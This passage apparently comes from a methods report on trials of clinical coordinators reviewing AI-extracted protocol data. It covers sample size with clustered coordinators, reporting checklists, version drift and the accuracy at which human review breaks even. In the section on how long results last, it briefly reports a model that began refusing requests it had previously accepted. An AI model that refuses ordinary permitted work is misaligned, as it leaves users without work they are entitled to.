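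A sloppy study is also more likely to pass a non-inferiority test. Careless graders, coordinators who barely look at the spreadsheet and secret chatbot use all make the conditions more alike. In a test for a difference, such problems usually hide a real effect, but in a non-inferiority test they can make a worse condition seem acceptable. The researchers should therefore show that the study could have detected good reviewing, for instance by including some protocols with planted errors and analysing them separately.

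### Many fields, few coordinators

The calculations so far treat every field as independent, but a careful coordinator will be careful on most of them. If each coordinator works in one condition and handles m fields, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation that comes from differences between coordinators. With 100 fields per coordinator and an ICC of 0.05, the required number of fields grows by a factor of 5.95, so a condition that would need 1,350 independent fields needs about 8,000 fields from 80 coordinators. Giving each coordinator more fields barely helps, because 100 fields from one person provide about as much information as 17 independent ones, and 1,000 provide about as much as 20.

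A study needs fewer coordinators if each works in both conditions, because differences in their general skill cancel out. The benefit of AI still varies between coordinators, and only including more of them can show by how much. The study also needs many protocols, because fields from the same protocol resemble each other even when the AI works alone.

Babaeipour and colleagues compared the scores from 97 tasks as if 97 people had done them, although only 13 people did. This could make the result look more or less certain than it is. A mixed-effects model, which allows for differences between coordinators and between protocols, would be better.

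### What the reporting guidelines leave out

Under CONSORT-AI, the standard checklist for reporting clinical trials of AI, researchers should state the version of the AI, how they selected its inputs, what its users needed to know, how its output affected decisions and what errors it made. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026) checked 74 reports of medical trials against it in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*. Only 23% fully reported the version, which also required details such as whether it had changed since earlier studies. The system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a model's answers, isn't on the checklist, and 27% of the reports gave it.

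*Principles and Guidelines* goes much further, with requirements for planning and analysis as well as reporting. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view. After trying out a protocol on volunteers, its researchers concluded that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for studies of how much AI helps people, and that a detailed description of how people use it is more valuable. They argue that regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. A hospital deciding whether to stop reviewing does need a yes-or-no answer, so it needs a hypothesis test. Description can still help explain the result, for example if coordinators turn out to skip the last pages of every spreadsheet.

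Neither CONSORT-AI nor the 33 guidelines recommend an AI-alone condition. Both were developed from trials that compare people who receive a treatment with people who don't, so a researcher could follow every item and still not know whether the AI needed human help.

### How long the result lasts

An AI model can change during a study without notice. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues saw a model start refusing requests it had previously accepted. Researchers should use a fixed version where the provider offers one. Otherwise, they should run all the conditions over the same weeks so that any change affects them equally.

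Even a fixed version soon becomes outdated. By the time Babaeipour and colleagues published their paper, a newer version of their system, using Claude models, averaged 87.8% on the same protocols, up from 69.6%. The new figure may be a little high if they tuned the system on those protocols, but it is 15 points above what coordinators achieved with the old version. Nobody has tested whether coordinators would improve the new version's results.

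IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* disagrees with people who want to abandon randomised trials because AI moves too fast for them. Organisations can run trials more cheaply by building them into software rollouts that are happening anyway. For example, a hospital group that has to install a system at one site after another can choose the order at random and compare the sites that have it with those still waiting.

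Results also stay useful for longer if researchers report the AI accuracy below which review helps. Suppose the coordinators corrected 35 of the AI's 100 wrong fields and introduced errors into 9 of its 900 right ones. Review then breaks even at an AI accuracy of 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.01), or about 97%. The researchers can report that review helped while the AI was less than 97% accurate, rather than only that it helped. The figure needs a range, because combining the ends of the 95% intervals for the two rates puts the break-even point anywhere from 93% to 99%.

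The rates may change with a new AI, so the condition is mainly useful for deciding when to test again. A hospital can keep a private set of protocols with known answers and test each new AI version on them without human help, which takes no coordinator time. If the AI's accuracy enters the break-even range, or its errors shift to different kinds of fields, the hospital should repeat the human-AI test. The human-alone scores usually remain valid for longer, unless the protocols or the coordinators have changed.
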